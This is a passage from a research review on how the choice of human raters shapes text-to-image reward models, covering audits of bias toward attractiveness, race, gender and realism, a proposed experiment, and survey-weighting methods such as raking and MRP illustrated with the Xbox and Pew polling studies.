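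Nayak and colleagues also found that Asian raters tended to give lower scores on several criteria. But raters in different countries saw different images, so we can't tell whether Asian raters were stricter or whether the generators drew Asian scenes worse. Separating the two would require showing the same images to people in several countries. Raters in different countries did agree on the larger differences between generators. GPT-Image consistently scored highest on prompt match, followed by Imagen 3. The other two, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, had close average scores, and their order varied between countries.

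People from the same country often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.32 for prompt match, 0.28 for image quality and 0.36 for the overall score. Nayak and colleagues suggest that recruiting many different people per country lowered these figures, which seems likely. With agreement this low, a claim about what Indians or Germans prefer describes an average over people whose ratings differ a lot.

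Automatic scorers correlated only weakly with the local raters. VIEScore, which uses a general-purpose AI model to judge images, had the highest correlation with the overall score, at 0.31. Human raters correlated with one another at only 0.42, so 0.31 is closer to human performance than it looks. Every scorer did poorly on image quality. UnifiedReward, a model trained on human judgments, reached 0.17, while the AI model it was built on reached only 0.01. The training on human judgments helped even though it didn't target cultural scenes.

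HPSv2 was relatively weak on the overall score. Nayak and colleagues think the likely reason is the limited range of annotators and prompts in its training data, but they didn't test this. HPSv2 also builds on CLIP, a much simpler model than the ones behind the best scorers, and it may not detect that a ritual is missing from an image. Hiring Indian raters would help with that only if the dataset also included images of Indian weddings.

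### Fitting a taste to each Pick-a-Pic user

*Personalize at Test Time* (October 2026) estimates how much the 631 most active users of the first version of Pick-a-Pic differ when they choose between two generated images for the same prompt. Studies of art and photographs don't show this.

An AI model labeled 50,000 of the dataset's images for about 512 visual attributes, such as art style, color palette and mood. A neural network compressed these labels into 50 dimensions, and an evaluator learned to score any image on each dimension. The evaluator also learned from users' choices, so the dimensions partly reflect general appeal. A user's personal reward is a weighted sum of the 50 scores:

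$$r_u(c, x) = \lambda_u \cdot s(c, x)$$

Here $s(c,x)$ is the list of scores for image $x$ and prompt $c$, and $\lambda_u$ is the list of weights for user $u$. Training fits the weights to the user's past choices by putting the difference between two images' rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula. Each user's weights are the sum of a common set and a personal deviation, with a penalty on large deviations. The weights of a user with few recorded choices therefore stay close to the common set.

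The full method predicted 77.1% of held-out choices correctly. To find out how much of that accuracy comes from accounting for personal taste, we need to compare it with a version that gives everyone the same weights but is otherwise as similar as possible.

| Weights | Evaluator keeps learning from users' choices | Evaluator stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 77.1% | 74.7% |
| Same for everyone | 69.5% | 65.9% |

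The fair comparisons are within each column, where personal weights add 7.6 or 8.8 points. Comparing 77.1% with 65.9% would overstate the importance of personal taste, because part of that gap comes from the evaluator's extra training.

The shared weights beat guessing by up to 20 points, so these users' tastes have a good deal in common. But personal weights helped, which they shouldn't have if everyone had the same taste. This counts against *PAL*'s suggestion that Pick-a-Pic's raters have similar tastes, unless the gain comes from images that appear in both the training and the held-out pairs.

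Each user judged images for their own prompts, so the weights may reflect what users requested rather than what they like. A user who always asks for watercolor landscapes will tend to choose images that look like watercolors, because those fit the prompts better, and will get a high weight on watercolor. Another user with the same taste who asks for photographs of cars will get a low one. Showing the same pairs to many users would remove this problem.

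The 631 users are also the heaviest contributors. They may have more settled tastes than a visitor who made only five choices, which would make them easier to predict individually. Or they may be more alike than the public, since they all enjoyed the same research app enough to keep using it. The study can't establish whether either is true, or whether the personal differences follow age or gender, because Pick-a-Pic identifies its users only by anonymous IDs.

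Mo and colleagues found a smaller gain in a different test on the second version of Pick-a-Pic. Given eight of a user's past preferences, their model predicted 61.7% of choices by 70 test users, compared with 57.7% for a version of PickScore that they trained on the same data. They also asked ten human experts to predict users' choices in 200 cases from those users' past choices. The experts were right 57.6% of the time and the model 60.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. A few earlier choices evidently don't reveal everything that determines the next one, whether because tastes are complicated or because people choose inconsistently.

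General reward models may miss improvements that matter to one person. When *Personalize at Test Time* used the personal weights to guide a generator, the AI model GPT-5.5 judged that the new images suited the user better than the ordinary ones in 63% of comparisons. Two general reward models, PickScore and HPSv2, favored the new images in 47.6% and 52.0% of cases. The 63% should be treated with some caution, because GPT-5.5 judged from a profile it had written itself and the users never rated the images. But a single score for everyone would naturally miss a change that suits one user and not another.

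### Agreement on defects and agreement on style

In the ratings that Nayak and colleagues collected, agreement was lowest on image quality, and when raters gave an image a low quality score, they cited visible flaws such as distortions 70.4% of the time. Although almost nobody wants an extra finger, these ratings don't directly support the idea that people agree more about defects than about style.

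People can share a preference and still give different answers if some of them don't notice a flaw. Suppose everyone dislikes malformed hands, but only 60% of raters look closely enough to see one in a pair of images. Those raters choose the other image, and the remaining 40% choose at random, so the better image gets 80% of the votes. The 20% who chose the malformed hand missed it, and a larger image or more time might change their answer. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, also falls when most images are of similar quality, because small rating errors then make up more of the variation.

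Researchers can distinguish careless disagreement from real disagreement by asking the same people twice. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* illustrates this with ratings of unfamiliar faces. For gender, people's own two sets of ratings correlated at 0.87 and different people's ratings correlated at 0.79, so raters agreed with one another nearly as well as with themselves. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37, so more of the disagreement came from lasting personal differences. Ratings of defects in generated images probably resemble the gender ratings, and ratings of style the dominance ratings, but none of the studies of generated images described here made this comparison.

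Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen asked about defects and preference separately. Their scores imply that Flux.1 beat DALL-E 3 in 56.4% of votes on which image looked more plausible and 55.3% of votes on preference, but only 50.6% of votes on prompt match. These totals average over many prompts, so they don't show how much people agreed about any one pair. The underlying data could show this, because the company that collected the votes has 26 per question on every pair and knows where the voters live. Publishing those votes by country would directly test whether people in different places prefer the same generated images.

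How much self-selection can distort the results depends on how closely the public is divided. The next table again assumes that people who prefer an image are three times as likely as others to volunteer.

| Public's support for an image | Support among volunteers |
|---|---|
| 95% | 98% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 60% | 82% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 30% | 56% |

The volunteers overstate public support for the image, which doesn't change the winner when most of the public prefers it but does when public support is between 25% and 50%. Few people knowingly prefer a malformed hand, so when raters judge defects, whether they pay attention matters more than who they are. To judge an image of a wedding or a religious ceremony, raters need to know what the event should look like. The choice of raters matters most when two competent images differ in lighting, color or polish, because there is no mistake to find and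 opinion is more likely to be divided.

Such pairs should become more common as generators improve. If the faces in the study by Leder and colleagues had had half the variance in average attractiveness, with private taste unchanged, the private share would have been 53% instead of 36%. Better generators have a similar effect when they produce fewer images that everyone would reject.

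## Do the raters' tastes show up in reward models and images?

If the people who rated images had unusual tastes, reward models trained on their choices should give skewed scores, and generators tuned on those scores should make skewed pictures. Four audits from 2025 and 2026 looked for such effects, and all found models that favor certain styles or kinds of people. It is harder to show that the raters' unusual tastes caused this. A reward model might learn to favor attractive faces from a few thousand AI art enthusiasts, but it would also learn this from a random sample of people if most people choose attractive faces.

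The same question applies to newer reward models. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026) tunes generators with PickScore and with a new reward model trained on about five million votes from Arena. The new model's developers first removed careless voters and poor prompts, but neither step makes the remaining voters more representative.

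### Museum art and the taste for realism

Taylor and colleagues ran the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored at least 6.5 out of 10, a cutoff that researchers often use for high-quality images.

| Museum department | Images | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 49 |
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 35 |
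| Photographs | 6,685 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 13 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 1 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 0 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 |

The 177 top images include no African, Islamic or Egyptian art, but they also include no Greek, Roman or medieval art, so a bias toward the West may not explain these absences. Much of the difference may come from the medium. Of the top images, 173 are oil paintings, Japanese woodblock prints, watercolors or photographs, so the predictor seems to score flat pictures higher than photographs of pots and statues. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. A fairer test of cultural bias would compare similar works, such as Persian and European paintings of similar subjects.

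The taste also may not be purely Western, since 55 of the 177 images are Japanese prints by two landscape artists, Hokusai and Hiroshige.

A second collection, WikiArt, consists mostly of paintings, which largely removes the problem of medium. It has 81,444 works, mainly by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Here, realistic works clearly scored higher. The predictor gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, two French painters of city streets. Only one of 762 Picassos scored that high, and none of the 479 works by Salvador Dalí did. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or more.

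Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits make up 39% of WikiArt but 73% of its top-scoring images. The cityscape result depends heavily on two painters, Cortès and Blanchard, who supply 70% of the top images in that genre if all their top works count as cityscapes. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism than of beauty.

They also examined the captions of about 1.2 billion web images that LAION had selected with the predictor. Among the roughly 625,000 images that scored at least 6.5, captions mentioned women more often than expected by chance, and men or LGBTQ+ people less often. Images with "woman" in the caption may be portraits more often, and portraits score well anyway, so this doesn't establish that the predictor would score a photograph of a woman above a matching photograph of a man.

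### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues simulated a leaderboard using rankings from their 47 participants, who had judged a mix of real and generated faces. The simulation compared real photographs that participants found less attractive, which averaged 34 out of 100, with generated faces that averaged 68. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning 67% of head-to-head votes.

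When the researchers chose more attractive real faces and less attractive generated ones, the real faces led by only 12 points. The attractiveness gap was also much smaller this time, 64 against 54, so the two results don't show how much attractiveness matters compared with being real. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, and may have rated a face higher because they had just ranked it first. Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as evidence that a leaderboard could be distorted, not as a measurement of any existing one. Real leaderboards also include many prompts that don't involve faces.

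Next, the researchers tested reward models directly. They took 100 photographs of faces and used an editing program to vary 40 attributes, such as blond hair or arched eyebrows, one at a time. They edited each attribute four times per photograph, at random strengths, for a total of 16,000 images. A positive correlation means that a model's score rises with the strength of the edit.

Attractiveness had the strongest correlation for four of the five models trained on human preferences: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS, where it tied with "pointy nose". For ImageReward, it ranked fourth, at 0.30.

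An edit meant to make a face more attractive might also smooth the skin or introduce errors, so the researchers also checked HPSv3 on two sets of real photographs with attractiveness labels. The correlation was 0.35 in both sets, which is weaker but can't be a side effect of editing. They didn't focus on the other models in this test because those had been trained only on generated images.

Attractiveness can outweigh obvious flaws in reward models' scores. In one example, Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator from 2022, made an attractive face with misshapen irises and unnatural teeth. Four reward models scored that image above a cleaner but unattractive face made by GPT-Image-2, from 2026.

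The effect also appears in generated images. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO, a method that raises an image's reward by repeatedly adjusting the random noise the generator starts from, while leaving the generator unchanged. They asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and used HPSv2.1 as the reward. The adjustment largely overrode the request. It raised the faces' average attractiveness from 0.15 to 0.87, as scored by an automatic classifier on a scale from 0 to 1.

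### The race and gender of the people shown

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used ReNO with three generators to see how several reward models change the people in an image. Some prompts asked for a full-body photo of a man or woman doing something ordinary, such as eating a pizza. Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The researchers counted all three of the classifier's levels of unsafe content, including the mildest, so most of the flagged images may not be explicit.

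For race, they started with images of people from different groups in 15 occupations. To make these, they searched for noise that would lead a generator to produce, for example, a Black female doctor when the prompt mentioned only a doctor. Then they optimized the image with the same neutral prompt. The share of non-White people who looked White afterwards was 89.2% with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with plain CLIP, the model HPS was built from.

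Generators often show White people when a prompt doesn't specify race, so some of this drift could have come from disturbing a carefully chosen starting point. However, when the researchers optimized for a lower reward instead, non-White people mostly stayed non-White, so the direction of the reward matters. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers identified race by comparing each image with photographs of real people in CLIP's own vector space. They also used a different optimization strength for each reward model, so the 53-point difference between HPS and CLIP doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

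Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of images that differed mainly in a person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest on average. The models also tended to score images of women higher relative to those of men in occupations where women hold a larger share of US jobs.

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, got a different result for race. They generated images of people from seven ethnic groups doing 42 everyday activities. HPSv2.0 scored the images of White people lowest, though the differences were small. The two audits used different images and prompts, so a model's racial ranking in one test may not hold in another.

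Testing on synthetic faces may partly explain the skin-tone preferences found in reward models. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in 54 generated images and 210 real photographs, leaving everything else unchanged. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor strongly favored darker skin on the generated faces but very slightly favored lighter skin on the real ones. On the real photographs, the predictor and PickScore tended to score the unaltered version highest, and they penalized the same change in brightness about as much when it affected only the background.

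Xu doesn't refute the findings on race, because skin lightness is only one of many features people use to perceive race. But the matched image sets that Abdel Magid and colleagues scored were synthetic too, and the large reversal on real faces is a good reason to repeat their test with real photographs.

### From preference data to video

Cai and colleagues traced gender bias through the preference data, the reward models trained on that data, and a video generator tuned with those models. Theirs is the only one of the four audits to look for the same bias at every stage.

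They began with pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman. In HPD v2, raters more often chose the man for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they more often chose the woman for 11 of 18. Neither split is strong evidence of a gender preference. If each activity were a coin flip, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time for HPD v2 and 48% of the time for Pick-a-Pic.

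The differences were clearer in the reward models. The next table shows how much higher each model scored men than women, in standard deviations, and the share of men among people in the videos after tuning. That share was 90% before tuning.

| Reward model | Men's score minus women's | Men in videos after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | −0.07 | Not tested |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
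| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |

HPSv2.0 is consistent with bias passing from data to model to video. It started as CLIP, and training on HPD v2 moved it strongly toward men, the same direction as the human choices. PickScore is weaker evidence for this. Its preference for women is nearly the same as CLIP's, so CLIP might have changed the videos in a similar way without any training on Pick-a-Pic. Tuning the video generator with plain CLIP would have tested this. HPSv2.1's preferences can't be traced to their source because its training data are unreleased.

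For video, Cai and colleagues report that tuning with either version of HPS reduced the overrepresentation of White people. But their published figures add up only if they compared each group with an equal share among the groups that appeared, and fewer groups appeared after tuning with HPS, which would raise that equal share. As a plain share of the people shown, White people made up 89% before tuning, and 87% after tuning with HPSv2.0, 93% with HPSv2.1 and 88% with PickScore, so preference tuning barely changed the existing imbalance.

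### Five explanations for the same bias

A bias in a reward model can come from who rated the images, from judgments most people share, from the wording of the question, from the image pairs the raters saw, or from the model that developers started with. The table shows how well each audit distinguishes these explanations.

| Possible source | Taylor and colleagues | Mannering and colleagues | Abdel Magid and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
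|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who rated | Documents only | Not tested | Not tested | Artificial labels |
| Shared judgments | Not tested | Small study of people | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wording | Documents only | Random assignment | Not tested | Not tested |
| Image pairs | Documents only | Not tested | Not tested | Same pairs in one experiment |
| Starting model | Not tested | CLIP for comparison | CLIP for comparison | CLIP for comparison |

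Taylor and colleagues quote the anthropologist Nick Seaver's point that an audit can't "explain conclusively how that disparate impact came about", so they reconstructed the predictor's history. They found that photographers supplied most of the ratings, which plausibly fits the predictor's preference for realistic pictures. The fit is imperfect, because AI enthusiasts, whom the developers expected to lean toward fantasy, rated about a third of the training images, yet Dalí's dreamlike paintings scored poorly. No experiment tested whether other raters would have produced a different predictor.

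The results on race also fit poorly with the simplest version of this explanation, in which raters favor people like themselves. The contractors who rated HPD v2 probably lived in China, but the audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranked Asian people lowest. The contractors could have preferred White faces for other reasons, or the ranking could have come from CLIP or the images.

Cai and colleagues showed that changing the labels alone can change a model. They made 2.94 million pairs in which a man and a woman of the same ethnicity did the same thing. In one copy the man always won, and in the other the woman always won. They trained a reward model on each copy, starting from CLIP and adding some ordinary HPD v2 pairs. The first model scored men 1.53 standard deviations above women, and the second scored women 0.74 above men. Men made up 98% of the people in videos from a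 generator tuned with the first model, and 65% with the second.

The images and the starting model were the same, so the labels must have caused the difference. But no real population is that unanimous. If two groups chose the man 55% and 45% of the time, their labels would differ far less, and the difference might be lost in training among everything else raters respond to.

The attractiveness result seems to reflect a tendency that many people share. Mannering and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a site for paid research studies, rather than through an AI art community, and these participants also ranked attractive faces higher. This fits the finding that people agree more about faces than about art. But Mannering and colleagues didn't compare demographic groups, so the tendency could be stronger in some than in others.

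The same study randomly assigned participants to one of two instructions, so the stronger effect under "aesthetic preference" can be attributed to the wording. The comparison between reward models is weaker evidence. ImageReward, whose annotators had instructions that stressed fidelity, showed the least attractiveness bias, but it also had different raters and images and was built on the BLIP model instead of CLIP.

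Giving some raters more weight than others wouldn't remove a preference that nearly all of them share, or change the question they answered. Mannering and colleagues instead corrected the scores directly. If $S$ is an image's original score and $A$ the predicted attractiveness of the face, the corrected score is

$$\hat{S} = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

They chose the two constants to make the corrected scores nearly independent of attractiveness while keeping them close to the originals. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction cut the scores' correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The method works only for a bias that someone has already identified and can measure, and someone has to decide that attractiveness shouldn't count.

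Raters' choices depend on the images they are shown as well as on their tastes. About 60% of the images used to train the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor were photographs, and most of the rest came from an early image generator. If the generated images had more visible flaws and therefore lower scores, the predictor would have learned to favor photorealism from almost any raters. White people appear in 43% of the preferred images that Cai and colleagues analyzed in HPD v2, but we can't infer much about raters' tastes from this without knowing how often White people appeared in the rejected images.

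The images available to raters may also explain some of PickScore's tendency to sexualize women. Pick-a-Pic's developers banned users who generated sexual images, but an earlier study cited by Abdel Magid and colleagues still found child sexual abuse material in the dataset.

CLIP learned from captioned web images before anyone trained it on preferences. Three of the audits score images with plain CLIP, which helps separate the patterns it already had from those added later. The attractiveness pattern in PickScore and HPSv2.1 doesn't appear in CLIP, which suggests that it came from later training. Later training seems to explain only part of the racial pattern, since optimizing for CLIP alone turned more than a third of non-White people White. The link between scores and US employment may also come from CLIP, whose training images would show more female nurses than male ones, although raters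 with the same stereotypes could produce it too.

Mannering and colleagues used the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor as a second comparison, describing it as a model without human preference training. But it learned from people's ratings, so it isn't a clean comparison. It showed no clear attractiveness pattern, which suggests that human ratings don't always produce this bias, and that the question raters were asked or the images they rated also matter.

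### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have asked different populations to judge the same pairs of generated images and then trained otherwise identical reward models on each population's answers. Such an experiment would directly test whether the choice of raters changes a model.

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this with real people. Its dataset, PAMELA, has about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from two recent generators. About 15 people rated each image, and the researchers recorded each rater's age, gender and nationality. They trained one model that takes a rater's background into account, then used it to steer a generator toward the predicted tastes of different age groups. Images for younger people had more saturated colors.

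Maerten and colleagues conclude that standard reward models have absorbed the tastes of dominant groups of annotators. Their evidence is indirect, because the age difference comes from the model's predictions and they didn't ask younger and older people to judge the resulting images. In a separate test with six users and 18 prompts, images optimized for HPSv3 finished 57 Elo points below the unoptimized ones, which corresponds to winning about 42% of votes. Different tastes could explain that, but so could over-optimizing the images for a higher score.

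A full experiment could extend the comparison described earlier between a reference sample of adults and new volunteers from AI art communities. Both groups would judge the same pairs, and each person would judge the same number so that heavy users don't dominate the training data.

About 145 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference in the choices themselves, assuming the groups differ by five percentage points in how often they choose the glossier image, each person makes 50 comparisons, and the within-rater correlation is 0.05. Training useful reward models would take more data. Maerten and colleagues used about 50,000 of their own ratings, plus two older datasets.

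The researchers would then train one reward model on each group's choices, with the same starting model, settings and random seeds. Two models trained on different people will disagree somewhat even if the people come from the same population. To measure this disagreement, the researchers could split each group in half at random and train a model on each half. If the models trained on volunteers' and the public's choices differ no more than the models trained on two halves of the same group, then the choice of raters made little detectable difference.

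Two additions would let the same experiment test the rival explanations. Half the raters in each group could be asked about image quality and the other half about personal preference, which would separate the effect of the question's wording from the effect of who the raters are. Repeating the training with a starting model other than CLIP would show which biases come from CLIP. If every trained model favored attractive faces, that would support a shared human tendency. If only the volunteers' models favored glossy portraits, the volunteers' tastes would be the likely cause.

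Raters should also see some pairs twice, to check whether one group is less attentive than the other. Researchers could then use each reward model to tune a copy of the same generator, and have new people from both populations compare the images without knowing which reward model was used.

Researchers could already run a small pilot with PAMELA by splitting its roughly 200 raters into two age groups, turning each person's ratings into comparisons and training a separate model on each group. Both groups would have rated many of the same images, but with only about 100 people in each, the pilot could detect only fairly large differences. It also couldn't compare AI art enthusiasts with everyone else unless the researchers went back and asked the raters how often they use an image generator.

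## Can survey weighting correct the sample?

Developers who already have a skewed dataset can try to correct it the way pollsters do, by counting some raters more than others so that the sample's recorded traits match those of a target population. This weighting requires no new votes, but it helps only if those traits account for the difference between the volunteers' tastes and the public's.

### Four ways to weight

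Suppose 1,000 volunteers compare images A and B, and 85% of the volunteers are men. Image A gets the votes of 70% of the men and 40% of the women, so it wins with 65.5% overall. If the target population is half men and half women, the simplest correction is post-stratification. It divides the population into cells, here men and women, and averages the cells' results in proportion to their size. If cell $j$ has $N_j$ people in the population and a share $\hat{y}_j$ of its raters prefer A, the estimate is

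$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_j N_j \hat{y}_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

Image A's share falls to 55%. We get the same answer by weighting each rater by their cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. That weight is 0.5/0.85 = 0.59 for a man and 0.5/0.15 = 3.33 for a woman.

The correction makes the estimate noisier, because 150 women now supply half of it. When the weights average 1, the design effect of unequal weights is the average squared weight:

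$$0.85 \times 0.588^2 + 0.15 \times 3.333^2 \approx 1.96$$

After weighting, the 1,000 volunteers are about as informative as 510 people with equal weights, and the margin of error grows from about three percentage points to more than four.

Post-stratification on several traits requires the population count for every combination of them, while raking requires only the total for each trait. Raking adjusts the weights to match one total, then the next, and repeats until the weights match all of them. In the next example, the sample has 100 people, and the population is 50% men and 40% under 35.

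| | Sample | Match gender | Match age | Match gender again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 35 | 60 | 35.3 | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Men 35 and over | 25 | 14.7 | 28.1 | 28.9 |
| Women under 35 | 10 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 18.9 |
| Women 35 and over | 5 | 16.7 | 31.9 | 31.1 |
| All men | 85 | 50 | 48.7 | 50 |
| All under 35 | 70 | 68.6 | 40 | 40.1 |

Matching the age total pushes the gender total slightly off, and another round nearly fixes both. The five older women each end up with a weight of about six, so a careless click from any of them moves the result by about six points.

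Propensity weighting compares the volunteers with a reference sample from the target population. Researchers pool the two samples and fit a model that predicts, from people's traits, whether a person came from the volunteers or the reference sample. If $p$ is the predicted probability that someone with a volunteer's traits is a volunteer, that volunteer's weight is

$$w = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The table shows the weights for 1,000 volunteers and a reference sample of 1,000, based only on how often people had used an image generator before the study.

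| Earlier use of image generators | Volunteers | Reference sample | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 400 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Sometimes | 500 | 180 | 0.36 |
| Never | 100 | 800 | 8 |

With a single trait, this is just post-stratification with the reference sample in place of a census. The model becomes useful with many traits, because most combinations of them are too rare to count directly.

Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) models the answers instead. It estimates the preference in each cell with a formula such as

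$$P(\text{prefers A}) = \text{logistic}(\alpha + a_{\text{gender}} + a_{\text{age}} + a_{\text{country}})$$

and then averages the cells by population share. Each $a$ is an adjustment for one category, such as people over 65. The model assumes that the adjustments for different ages come from a bell curve centered on zero, and it estimates the width of that curve from the data. If only a few raters are over 65, their adjustment stays close to zero unless their answers are very distinctive, so a handful of odd votes can't swing the estimate.

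MRP can also produce an estimate for a cell with no raters. If the sample includes no older women from Norway, the model combines the effects of gender, age and country estimated from other raters. The result is accurate only to the extent that these effects are additive.

### A weighted sample with the wrong winner

The four methods share an assumption, which is that among people with the same recorded traits, taking part is unrelated to taste:

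$$P(\text{takes part} \mid \text{traits}, \text{taste}) = P(\text{takes part} \mid \text{traits})$$

Elliott and Valliant (2017) explain in *Inference for Nonprobability Samples* that this assumption holds by design when researchers draw people at random and everyone responds. It is violated when people's tastes affect whether they end up in the sample.

Suppose that in the target population, 60% of men and 30% of women prefer image A. Then 45% of the population prefers A, and image B should win. The weighted estimate from the 1,000 volunteers was 55%, so weighting cut the error from 20.5 points to 10 but still picked the wrong image. Weighting corrected for the shortage of women, but not for the difference in taste between the volunteers and other people of the same sex.

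The selection on taste in this example is fairly mild. People who prefer A are 1.56 times as likely to volunteer as others of the same gender, which raises the share preferring A from 60% in the population to 70% among volunteers for men, and from 30% to 40% for women. The volunteers' answers would be the same if there were no such selection and the population figures really were 70% and 40%, so we need outside information to distinguish the two cases.

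Mercer (2017), in a talk on surveys and causal inference, adds the condition that the sample must not systematically miss any kind of person whose answers are distinctive. If people who find generated images ugly never open an image generator, the sample contains none of them for a developer to weight more heavily. Merging the empty cell with a similar one hides the gap, and MRP fills it with a prediction based on other people.

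Adding traits makes the assumption about taste more believable, since people who share ten traits are more alike than people who share two, but it also leaves more cells empty. Most disputes over weighting are about which traits justify the extra empty cells.

### Xbox players and the 2012 election

The best-known success for weighting started with a sample even more skewed than one that is 85% men. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) describes a poll on the Xbox gaming platform in the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Players received no invitation and had to find the poll on the Xbox home page. The poll collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample, compared with 47% of voters, and 65% of the sample was under 30, compared with 19% of voters. The unweighted answers pointed to a landslide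 for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

Before their first poll, players gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, political ideology and 2008 vote. Combinations of these traits define 176,256 cells, with an average of about two players per cell, too few for simple post-stratification. Wang and colleagues instead used MRP and took each cell's share of the electorate from 2008 exit polls. On the day before the election, their estimate of Barack Obama's support was 0.6 percentage points from the result. Among women aged 65 and over, a group one would expect to be rare among Xbox players, they estimated his support at 49.5%, close to the 48.5% in the exit poll.

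Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) tested how much the political questions contributed in *The Mythical Swing Voter*. When they adjusted the Xbox data only for demographics and state, Obama seemed to lose six points in the four days after a poor first debate. Adding party, ideology and past vote reduced the drop to between two and three points. Most of the apparent swing came from Democrats being less willing to answer polls that week. Adjusting for age and education couldn't correct for this, because a discouraged Democrat and an excited Republican can be the same age and have the same degree. The researchers also followed individual respondents, and only 0.5% switched from Obama to Romney around the debate.

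Over the whole 45 days, however, average estimates of Obama's support with and without the political questions in the adjustment differed by only about one point. Adjusting for the standard demographics and state had therefore already removed most of the original skew. This is plausible because young men were far more likely than others to own a games console, but among young men, owning one probably had little to do with how they voted.

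The choice of method also made some difference. Gelman, Goel, Rothschild and Wang report in *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data* that raking the Xbox answers by demographics, party and past vote changed the apparent Romney landslide to a plausible race. The raked figures were still consistently higher for Obama than the average of traditional polls, though that average is an imperfect standard because it ended up further from the election result than the MRP estimate did.

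### Why Pew's panels were harder to correct

Tests by the Pew Research Center are less encouraging. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) used more than 30,000 interviews from three companies that run online panels of volunteers. They compared the answers to 24 questions, on subjects such as smoking, voting and owning a tablet, with figures from high-quality government surveys.

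Before weighting, the answers were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. Weighting by age, sex, education, race and region reduced that to 7.6. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity reduced it to 6.0 with the best method, leaving about 70% of the original error. The choice of traits mattered much more than the weighting method. More elaborate methods were at most 0.3 points more accurate than raking on average, and raking was no more accurate with 8,000 interviews than with 2,000.

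The extra questions helped most on topics closely related to them. Weighting on demographics cut the average error on political engagement from 22.3 points to 19.4, and adding the political questions cut it to 10.6. The weighted samples still overstated turnout in the 2014 election by 17 points. Weighting can't correct false answers, and some respondents may have said they voted when they hadn't.

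Weighting made the estimates of personal finances worse. The volunteers were better educated than the public but also poorer. Giving educated people less weight corrected the imbalance in education, but it also gave better-off people less weight, so the weighted sample looked even poorer than the unweighted one. The same could happen with image preferences. If a volunteer sample had too many young people and too many fans of a glossy style, and the older volunteers were the keenest fans, weighting by age would move the estimate further from the public's taste.

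Differences in the samples and the questions help explain why the Xbox and Pew results differ. The Xbox sample was very unbalanced by age and sex, so demographic weighting had a large error to remove. The companies in Pew's test had already filled demographic quotas, so demographics couldn't explain most of the remaining error. The Xbox researchers also had one main outcome to predict and had asked respondents about its best predictor. Pew applied a single set of weights to 24 questions and didn't test MRP, which needs a separate model for each question.

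Pew's result is the more typical one. In a 2020 review of studies that checked volunteer samples against outside figures, Cornesse and colleagues list 15 whose researchers drew a conclusion about weighting. In 13 of them, the researchers concluded that it didn't reduce the bias enough, though they used their own, differing standards for what was enough. Britain's 2015 election polls also missed the result despite quotas and weights for age, sex, region, social grade and working status. Elliott and Valliant recount that an official review blamed unrepresentative samples.

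Image preference datasets resemble the harder cases. People joined Pick-a-Pic or an AI art channel because they were interested in generated images, and that interest is much more closely related to their image preferences than owning a console is to voting. Social media polls face a similar problem. Cerina and Duch note in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* that people's choice of platform often depends directly on their politics.

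### What would play the part of a past vote?

Past vote is an unusually good trait for weighting political polls because it strongly predicts the next vote, people made the choice before the survey began, and official counts show how many people chose each side. No trait in image preference research has all three advantages, but some come close.

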